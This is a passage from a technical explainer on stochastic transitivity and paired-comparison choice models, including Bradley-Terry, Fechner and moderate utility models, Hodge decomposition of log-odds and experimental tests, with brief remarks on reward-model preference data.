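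Fishburn's version, *monotone scalability*, only requires that raising an option's score never lowers its chance of winning and that raising its rival's score never increases it. He proved that, for a finite or countable set of options, a table has such scores exactly when it satisfies weak independence. This covers language models, since the set of all possible texts is countable. The proof starts from the relation "a does at least as well as b against every option". Weak independence guarantees that this relation holds in at least one direction for any two options, so all the options can be ranked, and an option's score marks its place in the ranking.

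These scores can be awkward to interpret. The sweet cup must have a higher score than the plain cup, so at least one pair of neighbouring cups must have different scores, even though the drinker chooses each of them half the time. Ryan therefore defined *strict scalability*, which also requires that a has a higher score than b exactly when a beats b. For countable sets of options, this is equivalent to SST. The equivalence can fail for uncountable sets, since Fishburn constructed a table that satisfies SST but has no scores, even of the monotone kind.

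*Simple scalability*, the older and more demanding version, requires an option's chance of winning to rise strictly with its own score and fall strictly with its rival's. Tversky and Russo proved it equivalent to strict stochastic transitivity, and so to substitutability and independence.

For simple scalability, an option's score can be its probability of beating a fixed reference option z. By independence, an option with a higher score than another does better against every opponent, and two options with the same score have the same chances against every opponent. The scores of a and b therefore determine P(a, b), which strictly increases with a's score and strictly decreases with b's. This construction fails for the table where every probability is 2/3, because B and C would have the same score when A is the reference option.

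### Fechner models

Fechner models, which include BTL and Thurstone's Case V, also require P(a, b) to be an increasing function of the difference u(a) − u(b) alone. They are named after Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, and are based on the idea that differences people notice equally often are equal in size.

Davidson and Marschak point out that the rule fails when people always make the same choice. Nearly everyone always takes six cents over five cents, and 5,000 dollars over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the rule would make the two differences in value equal. They avoid the problem by assuming that no probability is 0 or 1.

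They also give a condition that every Fechner model must satisfy, the *quadruple condition*:

if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d)

In terms of score differences, the premise is u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which is the conclusion.

The following table adds a response D to the running example. Each entry is the probability that the row option wins.

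| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Every column decreases strictly from top to bottom, so the table satisfies strict stochastic transitivity and simple scalability, but no Fechner model fits it. A beats B exactly as often as C beats D, so in a Fechner model the score difference between A and B would have to equal the one between C and D. A's lead over C would then equal B's lead over D, and P(A, C) would equal P(B, D), but in the table they are 0.85 and 0.90.

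Tables like this can arise when a given difference in quality is easier to notice in some ranges than in others. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs a scalable model in which an option with score x beats one with a lower score y with probability 1/2 + x²(x − y)/2, so the same gap counts for more when the better option has a high score. If four options have scores of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, the top option beats the second with probability 0.5625, and the third beats the last with the same probability. But the top option beats the third with probability 0.75, while the second beats the last with probability of about 0.835. No Fechner model allows these last two probabilities to differ when the first two are equal. Pan, in *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, reports an experiment whose results refute the Fechner hypothesis but support scalable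 choice probabilities.

Fechner models and simple scalability differ only with four or more options. For three options, strict stochastic transitivity guarantees a Fechner model if no probability is 0 or 1. Davidson and Marschak claim that strong stochastic transitivity (SST) is enough, but the table with three probabilities of 2/3 is a counterexample. In a Fechner model, its three score differences would all have to be the same positive number, but A's lead over C must be the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

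The quadruple condition is necessary for a Fechner model, and in 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that it is also sufficient for sets of finely graded options. In Davidson and Marschak's account of his result, the options must fill every gap. If one option beats a with probability above q and another beats it with probability below q, some option must beat a with probability exactly q. P(x, z) must also depend continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z). The quadruple condition then guarantees scores whose differences order the choice probabilities, and these scores are unique except for their zero point and unit. A handful of chatbot responses does not fill every gap, though lotteries over sums of money might come close.

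A finite set of options needs a stronger condition, *acyclicity*, which He and Natenzon give in a form due to Scott. Reshuffling the left-hand members of any list of pairs among themselves, and the right-hand members among themselves, gives a new list with the same total of score differences, because each score appears on each side as often as before. So if every pair in the old list has at least as high a probability as the pair in the same position in the new list, none can have a higher probability.

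In the four-option table, the pairs (A, B), (B, D) and (C, C) have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Reshuffling them gives (C, D), (A, C) and (B, B), with probabilities of 0.6, 0.85 and 0.5. The original list is at least as high in every position and higher in one, so the table violates acyclicity. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki showed in 2015 that a finite table with no zero probabilities has a Fechner model exactly when it satisfies acyclicity.

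### Dividing by a distance

The moderate utility model, which includes nested logit and divides the score difference u(a) − u(b) by a distance d(a, b), explains how SST can fail while MST holds. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed the model in 1976 and showed that it implies MST. His argument needs only a few steps. Suppose a is at least even with b, and b with c, and let m be the smaller of the two pairs' ratios of score difference to distance. Then

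u(a) − u(b) ≥ m · d(a, b) and u(b) − u(c) ≥ m · d(b, c)

Adding the two inequalities gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ m · [d(a, b) + d(b, c)]. By the triangle inequality, the sum in brackets is at least d(a, c), so the ratio for a and c is at least m. P(a, c) is therefore at least the smaller of P(a, b) and P(b, c). If the ratios for the two known pairs differ, one of the inequalities is strict and P(a, c) exceeds the smaller probability, which is why the model matches the stricter version of MST.

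He and Natenzon proved the converse, that any finite table satisfying the stricter version has a moderate utility model. They rank the options by the majority relation and use the ranks as scores. They then choose the distances so that the ratios have the same order as the probabilities, with a large constant in the formula to ensure that the distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

In the running example with P(A, C) = 0.7, the log-odds for A–B, B–C and A–C are 0.405, 1.386 and 0.847. If neighbouring scores differ by 1 and the link is logistic, the distances must be 2.47, 0.72 and 2.36. The direct distance from A to C is shorter than the 3.19 through B, as the triangle inequality requires. In this model, B and C are close together and A is far from both. Raters might find B and C easy to compare because they are two drafts of the same text, while A takes a different approach.

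Elimination by aspects, a theory of choice by Restle and Tversky, gives the distance a concrete meaning. Each option has weighted features, and a choice between two options depends only on the features they don't share. The probability of choosing an option is the weight of its own unshared features divided by the weight of all unshared features. Suppose the bicycle's features have a total weight of 10, the pony's also 10, and the bell 1. The two bicycles differ only in the bell, so the child always picks the one with the bell. The child picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony with probability 11/21, or about 0.52. He and Natenzon show that this is a moderate utility model in which the distance is the total weight of the unshared features.

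Dropping the triangle inequality gives the *weak utility* model, which He and Natenzon proved equivalent to WST for finite sets. Without the inequality, the model can fit almost any probabilities, because each pair can have whatever distance its probability requires. If P(A, C) were 0.55 in the running example, with the same scores and link, the distance between A and C would have to be about 9.97, more than three times the distance through B. No other choice of scores would satisfy the triangle inequality, because 0.55 is below MST's limit of 0.6.

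### The ladder from WST to BTL

The main conditions can be ranked by strength, and each has a matching model. Each example in the last column gives a value for P(A, C), with P(A, B) fixed at 0.6 and P(B, C) at 0.8.

| Condition | Matching model | Example that satisfies it but fails the row below |
|---|---|---|
| WST | Weak utility: score difference divided by a distance without the triangle inequality | P(A, C) = 0.55 |
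| MST (stricter version) | Moderate utility: the same form with the triangle inequality | P(A, C) = 0.7 |
| SST | Strict scalability | P(A, C) = 0.8 |
| Strict stochastic transitivity | Simple scalability | the four-option table |
| Acyclicity | Fechner models | P(A, C) = 0.9 |
| Product rule | BTL | – |

The equivalences in the two lowest rows also require that no probability is zero. The example with P(A, C) = 0.9 fits a Fechner model whose link maps score differences of 1, 2 and 3 to probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The example fails the product rule because the odds of A over C are 9, whereas BTL requires 6.

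A standard reward model is always on the lowest row of the table, whatever its training data, so its predicted probabilities satisfy every condition listed. A developer therefore learns nothing about the raters by finding that these probabilities are transitive.

Some models with scores and noise satisfy none of these transitivity conditions. In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison relaxed the assumptions of Thurstone's Case V in different ways to obtain 42 models, and found that stochastic transitivity can fail in most of them. Linear-order mixtures, in which each choice comes from a ranking drawn at random, can even produce the adviser's majority cycle.

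### How much each condition excludes

If P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both 0.95, WST allows P(a, c) to be 0.51, whereas MST requires at least 0.95. He and Natenzon measure this difference more generally by counting orderings of the probabilities. They number the options so that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on, and assume that no two probabilities are equal. WST then allows the pairs' margins to be in any order of size.

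Three options have three pairs, so there are six possible orderings. MST excludes the two in which P(1, 3) is the smallest probability and keeps the other four. SST requires P(1, 3) to be the largest, which leaves two. The number of orderings grows quickly with more options, and the conditions exclude an increasing share of them:

| Number of options | Orderings allowed by WST | Share that MST keeps | Share that SST keeps |
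|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 720 | under 1/4 | 1/45 |
| 5 | 3,628,800 | under 1/17 | 1/4,725 |

The MST figures come from He and Natenzon. The SST figures follow from counting the orderings in which P(i, k) is larger than both P(i, j) and P(j, k) whenever j lies between i and k. He and Natenzon also proved that, as the number of options grows, MST's share of the orderings allowed by WST approaches zero, as does SST's share of those allowed by MST.

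These shares show how much information a condition supplies about pairs that nobody has compared. By this measure, MST is midway between WST and SST for three options, but for four it excludes more than three quarters of the orderings that WST allows. The shares count every ordering equally, so they are not probabilities that real data will violate a condition.

With four or more options, Fechner models exclude some orderings that SST allows. For four options, SST allows 16 orderings, and score differences can produce only ten of them. The BTL model allows all ten, because any set of scores can go through the logistic function, but it also restricts the sizes of the probabilities. For example, the values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 come in the same order as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.857, but BTL can fit only the second set, where P(A, C) is 0.857.

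## What does each model say about cycles?

Writers on choice use the word "intransitive" for three things. An *answer cycle* occurs when someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A in three single choices. A *majority cycle* occurs when the probabilities of those three choices are all above one half. A person has a *cyclic preference* when, at one moment, she would rather have A than B, B than C, and C than A.

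A simple rule can produce a cyclic preference. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate of two responses, unless the difference in accuracy is small, in which case she picks the shorter one. Of three responses, A is the shortest and least accurate, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is in between. The rater picks A over B and B over C because those differences in accuracy are small, but she picks C over A because that difference is large. Tversky studied rules of this kind in 1969.

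WST and the stronger conditions exclude majority cycles but not cyclic preferences, because people with and without cyclic preferences can produce the same table of probabilities. If someone holds the rater's cyclic preference half the time and its reverse the other half, she picks each option in each pair with probability one half. That table satisfies WST and all the stronger conditions, including BTL with three equal scores, although her preferences are cyclic at every moment. Conversely, the adviser with the three meeting places makes choices that form a majority cycle, but she never has a cyclic preference.

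### Cycles in single answers

Answer cycles occur even when BTL fits perfectly. In the running example, where P(A, B) is 0.6 and P(B, C) is 0.8, three independent answers, one for each pair, form a cycle about 13.7 percent of the time.

The rate can go up to 25 percent. Under BTL, the probability of one direction is

v(a) · v(b) · v(c) / [(v(a) + v(b)) · (v(b) + v(c)) · (v(c) + v(a))]

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the denominator is at least 8 · v(a) · v(b) · v(c). Each direction of the cycle therefore has a probability of at most 1/8, and the two together have a probability of at most 1/4. The total reaches 1/4 only when all three weights are equal. Every choice is then a coin toss, and two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers are cyclic.

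MST also limits the rate of answer cycles to one quarter. For given values of P(a, b) and P(b, c), both at least one half, the rate is highest when P(a, c) is as low as the condition allows. Under MST, that minimum is the smaller of P(a, b) and P(b, c). If it equals p, the rate is p(1 − p), which is never more than one quarter. WST alone allows a rate of almost one half, which occurs when P(a, b) and P(b, c) are close to 1 and P(a, c) is just above one half.

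Answer cycles are therefore evidence against BTL only if they occur in more than a quarter of triples of independent answers, or occur more often in one direction than the other. A difference between the directions refutes BTL but does not show that anyone has a cyclic preference. If P(A, C) is 0.7 in the running example, 14.4 percent of triples form the cycle A over B over C over A and 5.6 percent form the reverse. Someone with the fixed ranking A, B, C and error rates of 40, 20 and 30 percent on the three pairs would produce the same percentages.

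Several economists have nevertheless tested regret theory this way. The theory assumes that people anticipate regretting that they turned down an option, and it predicts a particular cycle. The usual test checks whether this cycle is more common than its reverse. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the predicted cycle could be more common than its reverse and still be arbitrarily rare.

The rate of answer cycles also depends on how the experimenter groups the questions, even when the choice probabilities are the same. If the student asks his adviser about all three pairs on the same day, her answers never form a cycle. If he asks about each pair on a teaching day drawn at random, a third of the triples are cyclic (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). The cycle rate varies in the same way under the BTL model when its choice probabilities come from random impressions. A person whose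 impressions of A, B and C stay fixed for all three questions never gives cyclic answers, while one who forms new impressions for each question gives them 13.7 percent of the time.

For larger sets, Kendall and Smith found a formula for the number of cyclic triples when someone has answered every pair once. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give it in a form that needs only each option's wins and losses:

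number of cyclic triples = m(m² − 1)/24 − (1/8) · Σ (wins − losses)²

With five options, there can be at most five cyclic triples, and answering by coin toss produces 2.5 on average. But the count is a poor measure of how far someone is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who compares 102 shapes numbered from 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. Her answers contain one cyclic triple if the exception is that she prefers shape 0 to shape 2, but 100 if it is that she prefers shape 0 to shape 101. In both cases, reversing that one answer restores the ranking.

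Some studies test whether cyclic patterns are more common than chance would produce, rather than just counting them. This test quickly becomes weaker as the number of options grows. Five options allow 1,024 patterns of answers, and only 120 of them are rankings, so answering by coin toss would produce a cycle 88 percent of the time. A group could produce cycles 80 percent of the time and still be classified as transitive.

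Random answers can also produce majority cycles in the counts. Someone who is indifferent between three options and answers each question at random chooses either option in a pair with probability one half. If an experimenter asks about each pair an odd number of times, every pair has a majority winner, and the three majorities form a cycle in a quarter of such experiments, no matter how many times each pair is repeated.

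### Majority cycles from consistent rankings

In Condorcet's voting paradox, equal shares of a population have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities of two thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though no individual has cyclic preferences or has made an error.

A *linear-order mixture* generalizes this example to any population of rankings. It assigns a probability to every complete ranking without ties, and these probabilities can be anything that sums to one. The choice probabilities follow by addition:

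P(a, b) = the total probability of all rankings that put a above b

When a mixture of rankings describes one person, each ranking represents a state of mind that she passes through. Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that mixtures of rankings are equivalent to random-utility models whose only restriction on the noise is that exact ties have probability zero. The noise for one option may therefore depend on the noise for another.

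BTL and Thurstone's Case V are both linear-order mixtures, but neither can produce a majority cycle. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove that cycles are impossible in every model that gives each option one score and adds independent noise with the same distribution. The difference between two noise terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher score wins more than half the time. Majority preferences therefore follow the order of the scores.

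Independent noise alone isn't enough to exclude cycles. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron:

| Die | Faces | Beats | With probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | B | 2/3 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | C | 2/3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | D | 2/3 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | A | 2/3 |

Each die is a random utility, and the rolls are independent. The cycle is possible because the dice's distributions differ in more than spread. If every die were symmetric about its mean, the difference between two rolls would also be symmetric, so the die with the higher mean would win at least half the time. The cycle depends on asymmetric dice such as A, which usually rolls a little above its mean and sometimes far below it.

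Independence limits how strong a majority cycle can be. Makhijani and Ugander cite Trybula's 1965 proof that the smallest probability in the cycle is at most 0.618 for three options and 2/3 for four, and stays below 3/4 however many options there are. Condorcet's population exceeds the bound for three options because its members' opinions of A, B and C are correlated. For mixtures of linear orders in general, the smallest probability in a cycle of m options is at most (m − 1)/m, because a ranking can agree with at most m − 1 of the m comparisons. This limit is 2/3 for three options and approaches 1 as the cycle gets longer.

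### The triangle inequality

Linear-order mixtures allow majority cycles, but they don't allow every table. For any three options they require that

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1

To see why, we can write 1 for each preference that a single ranking contains and 0 for each that it doesn't. If the ranking puts a above b and b above c, it also puts a above c, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In every other ranking, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the sum is at most 1. The average over all the rankings in the population is therefore also at most 1.

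Moving the terms around gives a lower limit on P(a, c), which is P(a, b) + P(b, c) − 1. It can be above or below the limit from WST:

| P(a, b) and P(b, c) | Linear-order mixture | WST | MST | BTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | at least 0.4 | at least 0.5 | at least 0.6 | 0.857 |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | at least 0.333 | at least 0.5 | at least 0.667 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | at least 0.8 | at least 0.5 | at least 0.9 | 0.988 |

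In the running example, P(A, C) can therefore be as low as 0.4, which creates a majority cycle. This happens when 40 percent of people rank the options ABC, 40 percent rank them BCA and 20 percent rank them CAB.

When majorities are large, the mixture is stricter than WST. Regenwetter and colleagues include a second adviser in their story, who picks A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each, and A over C 70 percent of the time. His majority choices form a ranking, so he satisfies WST. But changing rankings can't produce his choices, because he would have to pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. A student using WST would therefore trust him and wrongly suspect the first adviser, whose preferences are always consistent.

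The triangle inequality also sets a minimum on how often the second adviser's preferences are cyclic, if each of his answers matches his preference at that moment. He prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9, and C to A with probability 0.3, so on average he holds 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1 of these preferences. A ranking contains at most two of them, so he must hold all three, which form a cycle, at least 10 percent of the time.

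This conclusion depends on ruling out mistakes. An adviser with the fixed ranking ABC who errs 10 percent of the time on each of the first two choices and 30 percent of the time on the third would produce the same choice probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that a linear-order mixture excludes indifference as well as cyclic preferences, so a violation in a forced-choice task may only show that people had no strict preference between some options. Violating the triangle inequality is therefore weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than it appears, although it refutes the account in which choices vary only because people's rankings vary.

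Neither WST nor the mixture implies the other. For three options, WST allows three quarters of all combinations of choice probabilities, the mixture allows two thirds, and five eighths satisfy both. For five options, the mixture allows about 5 percent of combinations, compared with nearly 12 percent for WST.

For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are sufficient as well as necessary, so any table that satisfies them all can come from some population of rankings. Five options have 20 such inequalities. With six or more options, a table can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not come from any population of rankings, so further conditions are needed. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a complete list has 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven, including the requirements that each probability lie between 0 and 1. For eight options, it has at least 488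 million.

### A moderately transitive table without rankings

MST implies every triangle inequality, because the smaller of two probabilities is never less than their sum minus one. So with five or fewer options, every table that satisfies MST could come from a population of consistent rankings. He and Natenzon give a counterexample with six options, adapted from an example by de Souza. Their table leaves one quantity open, and the version below sets it to 0.12. Each entry is the probability that the row option wins.

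| | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 | against 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 0.54 |

The majority relation ranks the options from 1 to 6, and the table satisfies MST. To prove that no population of rankings produces it, He and Natenzon look at the preferences 3 over 4, 5 over 1, and 6 over 2. No single ranking in such a population could contain two of them:

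1. Everyone prefers 2 to 3 and 4 to 6. Someone who puts 3 above 4 therefore has the order 2, 3, 4, 6 and can't put 6 above 2.
2. Everyone prefers 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. Someone who puts 3 above 4 has the order 1, 3, 4, 5 and can't put 5 above 1.
3. Everyone prefers 2 to 5 and 1 to 6. Someone who puts 6 above 2 has 6 above 5, while someone who puts 5 above 1 has 5 above 6. Nobody can do both.

The three groups of people don't overlap, so their shares can't add up to more than 1, but in the table they add up to 0.54 + 0.38 + 0.38 = 1.30.

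The unanimous preferences simplify the proof, but the result doesn't depend on them. With 0.99 in place of every 1 in the table, MST still holds, and each pair of groups can overlap by at most 2 percent of the population. The shares could then add up to at most 1.06, still well below 1.30.

With enough options, therefore, neither MST nor the linear-order mixture implies the other. Condorcet's population violates MST, and the table of six options satisfies MST but no population of rankings produces it. BTL is stricter than both, since every BTL table satisfies MST and comes from a random-utility model.

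### Splitting log-odds into scores and a remainder

The product rule determines whether a table fits BTL exactly. The *Hodge decomposition*, named after the geometer W. V. D. Hodge, measures how large the misfit is. Jiang and colleagues apply it to a network in which the options are points and each compared pair is a line between two of them. Several measures of preference can be attached to the lines, and the one that corresponds to Bradley-Terry is the log-odds:

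Y(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / P(b, a)]

Swapping a and b changes the sign of Y(a, b). The sum around a triangle, Y(a, b) + Y(b, c) + Y(c, a), is called the triangle's *curl*. When written in logarithms, the product rule requires every curl to be zero.

The decomposition writes each log-odds as a score difference plus a remainder:

Y(a, b) = [s(a) − s(b)] + R(a, b)

It chooses the scores that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. If people have compared every pair equally often, each option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of options m. Each option's remainders then sum to zero over its opponents, so they circulate among the options without favouring any of them. Summed over all pairs, the squares of the two parts also add up to the squares of the original log-odds, which gives the share of the total that the scores explain.

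In the 2/3 cycle, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A, so each log-odds is ln 2, or 0.693. A's log-odds are +0.693 against B and −0.693 against C. These sum to zero, so A's score is zero, and the same calculation gives zero for B and C. The score differences are therefore all zero, and the remainder contains all of the log-odds. The best-fitting scores predict a probability of one half for every pair, although the favoured item in each pair has a true probability of two thirds.

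The running example gives intermediate cases when P(A, C) varies:

| Table | Log-odds A–B, B–C, C–A | Curl | Cyclic share of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A, C) = 0.857 (BTL) | 0.405, 1.386, −1.792 | 0 | 0% |
| P(A, C) = 0.7 | 0.405, 1.386, −0.847 | 0.944 | 10.6% |
| P(A, C) = 0.4 | 0.405, 1.386, 0.405 | 2.197 | 71.5% |
| The 2/3 cycle | 0.693, 0.693, 0.693 | 2.079 | 100% |

With three options, each pair's remainder is a third of the curl. When P(A, C) is 0.7, this is about 0.315 in the direction A over B over C over A. The scores still rank A first, but A's lead over B shrinks from 0.405 to 0.091. When P(A, C) is 0.4, the scores are 0 for A, 0.327 for B and −0.327 for C, which puts B above A and A above C even though the majority prefers A to B and C to A.

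Jiang and colleagues call the remainder cyclic, but it measures distance from BTL rather than the amount of inconsistency in people's preferences. It can appear without a majority cycle, as in the table with P(A, C) at 0.7, where the majority relation is a ranking. It can also appear when people's choices follow scores exactly but with a link other than the logistic. If P(A, C) is 0.9, for example, a Fechner model fits, yet the log-odds have a curl of −0.405. The cyclic share in that case is only 0.8 percent, and all of it comes from measuring preference on the wrong scale.

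Sampling error also produces a remainder. Suppose BTL is true in the running example and an experimenter collects 20 answers for each pair. The estimated curl then has a standard deviation of about 0.96, slightly more than the curl of 0.944 in the table with P(A, C) at 0.7. Twenty answers per pair are therefore too few to distinguish that table from BTL by its curl.

Jiang and colleagues also consider the margin of victory, P(a, b) − P(b, a). If people have compared every pair equally often, the least-squares scores for the margins rank the options by Borda score, an option's average probability of beating the others. The method also extends the Borda ranking to data with missing comparisons.

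When comparisons are missing, a table can have no curl and still not fit any scores. Suppose an experimenter compares Efron's dice only in the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. These pairs contain no triangle, so there is no curl to calculate, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 4 ln 2, or 2.77, instead of zero. Jiang and colleagues call this part of the remainder *harmonic*. It comes from loops of more than three options and disappears once people have compared every pair. Comparing A with C would split the loop into two triangles. C beats A with probability 5/9, so A, B and C form a majority cycle.

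Jiang and colleagues suggest that the type of remainder indicates which parts of a ranking to trust. In their example, food lovers' preferences may form cycles among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The remainder is then mostly curl, and the ranking is reliable between groups but not within them. However, when people have compared every pair, the harmonic part is always zero, and a large curl could just as well come from triangles that span both groups, so one has to check which triangles it comes from.

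When the comparison network has no loops, as in most reward-model datasets, scores can reproduce any log-odds exactly, leaving no remainder. This is true even if the population's preferences over the full set of responses form a majority cycle.

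## Do human choices satisfy these conditions?

Experiments have repeatedly found violations of SST, which also contradict BTL and every other model that implies SST. Violations of WST are much rarer, and psychologists and economists still dispute whether any of them come from cyclic preferences.

### Similar options are easier to compare

In a 1969 study, Tversky and Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. From these rectangles, He and Natenzon pick out three. The second and third have equal areas but different shapes, and inmates comparing the two chose each half the time. The first is slightly larger than both and has nearly the same shape as the second. The inmates chose it over the second 85 percent of the time but over the third only 67 percent of the time, although the difference in area was the same.

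The inmates chose the second and third rectangles equally often when comparing them, so SST and BTL both require the first to be chosen at the same rate against each. If each pair had the same number of answers, the best-fitting BTL scores would give the first rectangle a 78 percent chance of being chosen over the second and a 74 percent chance over the third. They would also give the third a 57 percent chance of being chosen over the second, instead of the observed 50 percent, even though the two have equal areas.

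One explanation is that people make nearly the same error about two similar shapes. Someone who overestimates the area of a tall rectangle will overestimate another tall rectangle by about as much, and the two errors cancel in the comparison. Thurstone's general theory allows for this, because the noise for one option can be correlated with the noise for another. If each impression has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of

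√(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two noise terms. Suppose the noise for the first and third rectangles is uncorrelated. A success rate of 67 percent then means that the first has a lead of 0.62. The same lead gives 85 percent against the second rectangle if the correlation for that pair is 0.82. This version of Thurstone's theory is a moderate utility model, in which the standard deviation of the difference serves as the distance.

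Savage's example of the two bicycles and the pony works the same way, because the bicycles differ only in the bell, while a bicycle and the pony differ in many respects.

*A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012) reports the same effect in choices between gambles. The researchers tested 22 male students at the California Institute of Technology and excluded one whose choices were erratic. For each student, they first found two gambles that he liked about equally. The low-risk gamble offered roughly a 70 percent chance of 20 dollars, and the high-risk one offered roughly a 30 percent chance of a larger prize, set individually. The student then saw both gambles and a third, called the decoy, for eight seconds. One of the three disappeared, and he had two seconds to choose between the others.

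He and Natenzon report the choices students made when the decoy stayed on the screen. When the decoy had a larger prize and a higher probability of winning than the low-risk gamble, students chose it over that gamble 95 percent of the time, but over the high-risk gamble only 78 percent of the time. When the decoy was worse than the low-risk gamble in both respects, they chose the low-risk gamble over it 96 percent of the time, but the high-risk gamble over it only 67 percent of the time.

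Soltani and colleagues excluded these trials from their analysis because they had added them only to stop students from guessing which gamble would disappear. They also found that most students did not choose the two original gambles equally often, despite the tailoring. But SST fails even without an exact tie, because one of the two results violates it whichever original gamble was chosen slightly more often. If it was the low-risk gamble, SST would require the better decoy to beat the high-risk gamble at least 95 percent of the time. If it was the high-risk gamble, SST would require that gamble to beat the worse decoy at least 96 percent of the time.

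### Differences in taste can look like difficulty

These percentages combine the choices of many people, which allows another explanation. *Is Complexity the Problem?* illustrates it with an experiment on snack foods by Clithero. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 percent of the time. SST requires at least 84 percent for the last pair. One could conclude that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, but the following population produces the same figures without anyone finding any choice difficult:

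| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

Most people in this population prefer KitKat to M&M's, whether they prefer chocolate or fruit. The 84 percent therefore reflects agreement about two similar products, while the 61 percent reflects a split between chocolate lovers and fruit lovers.

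*Is Complexity the Problem?* tests this explanation on the snack data and on an experiment in which people judged how similar images were, by checking whether the observed frequencies could be an average over people who each satisfy simple scalability, after allowing for sampling error. In both experiments, differences between people explained the failures of SST better than differences in difficulty did, accounting for more of the real data and ruling out more randomly generated data. However, no population of people who each satisfy simple scalability could produce probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, though one person who finds A and C hard to compare could.

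The rectangle and lottery results might also be partly due to differences between people, although Soltani and colleagues adjusted the gambles to each student's attitude to risk. Separating the two explanations requires each person to answer the same questions many times. But BTL fails under either explanation, because it allows only one score per option and assumes the same noise for every pair.

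The table below compares these results with the MST and SST limits and the BTL prediction. The last row comes from a 2015 experiment by Lea and Ryan, also reported by He and Natenzon, in which female túngara frogs chose between the calls of three males.

| Options a, b, c | P(a, b) | P(b, c) | MST: P(a, c) at least | SST: P(a, c) at least | BTL prediction | Observed P(a, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
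| First, second and third rectangle | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Better decoy, low-risk, high-risk | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| High-risk, low-risk, worse decoy | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Frog calls B, A and C | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

No row contains a majority cycle, so the options in each row can be ranked to match every majority preference, apart from ties. BTL's predictions are still off by 17 to 29 percentage points. A different link function would not help, because every Fechner model satisfies SST and these data violate it.

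### Tversky's gambles

Similarity alone does not explain a violation of WST, because a moderate utility model never produces one. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed seven earlier preference experiments that had found no significant violation of WST. He designed his gambles to find out whether he could produce reliable intransitivity at all.

Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5. From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so the fifth, gamble e, offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4. The expected winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Tversky printed the prize on each card as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance harder to judge than small differences in prize.

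He expected some people to follow a *lexicographic semiorder*, the kind of rule used by the rater who compares responses by accuracy first and length second. They would choose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, and the better chance otherwise. They would therefore choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a, because the chances of winning with a and e differ too much to ignore.

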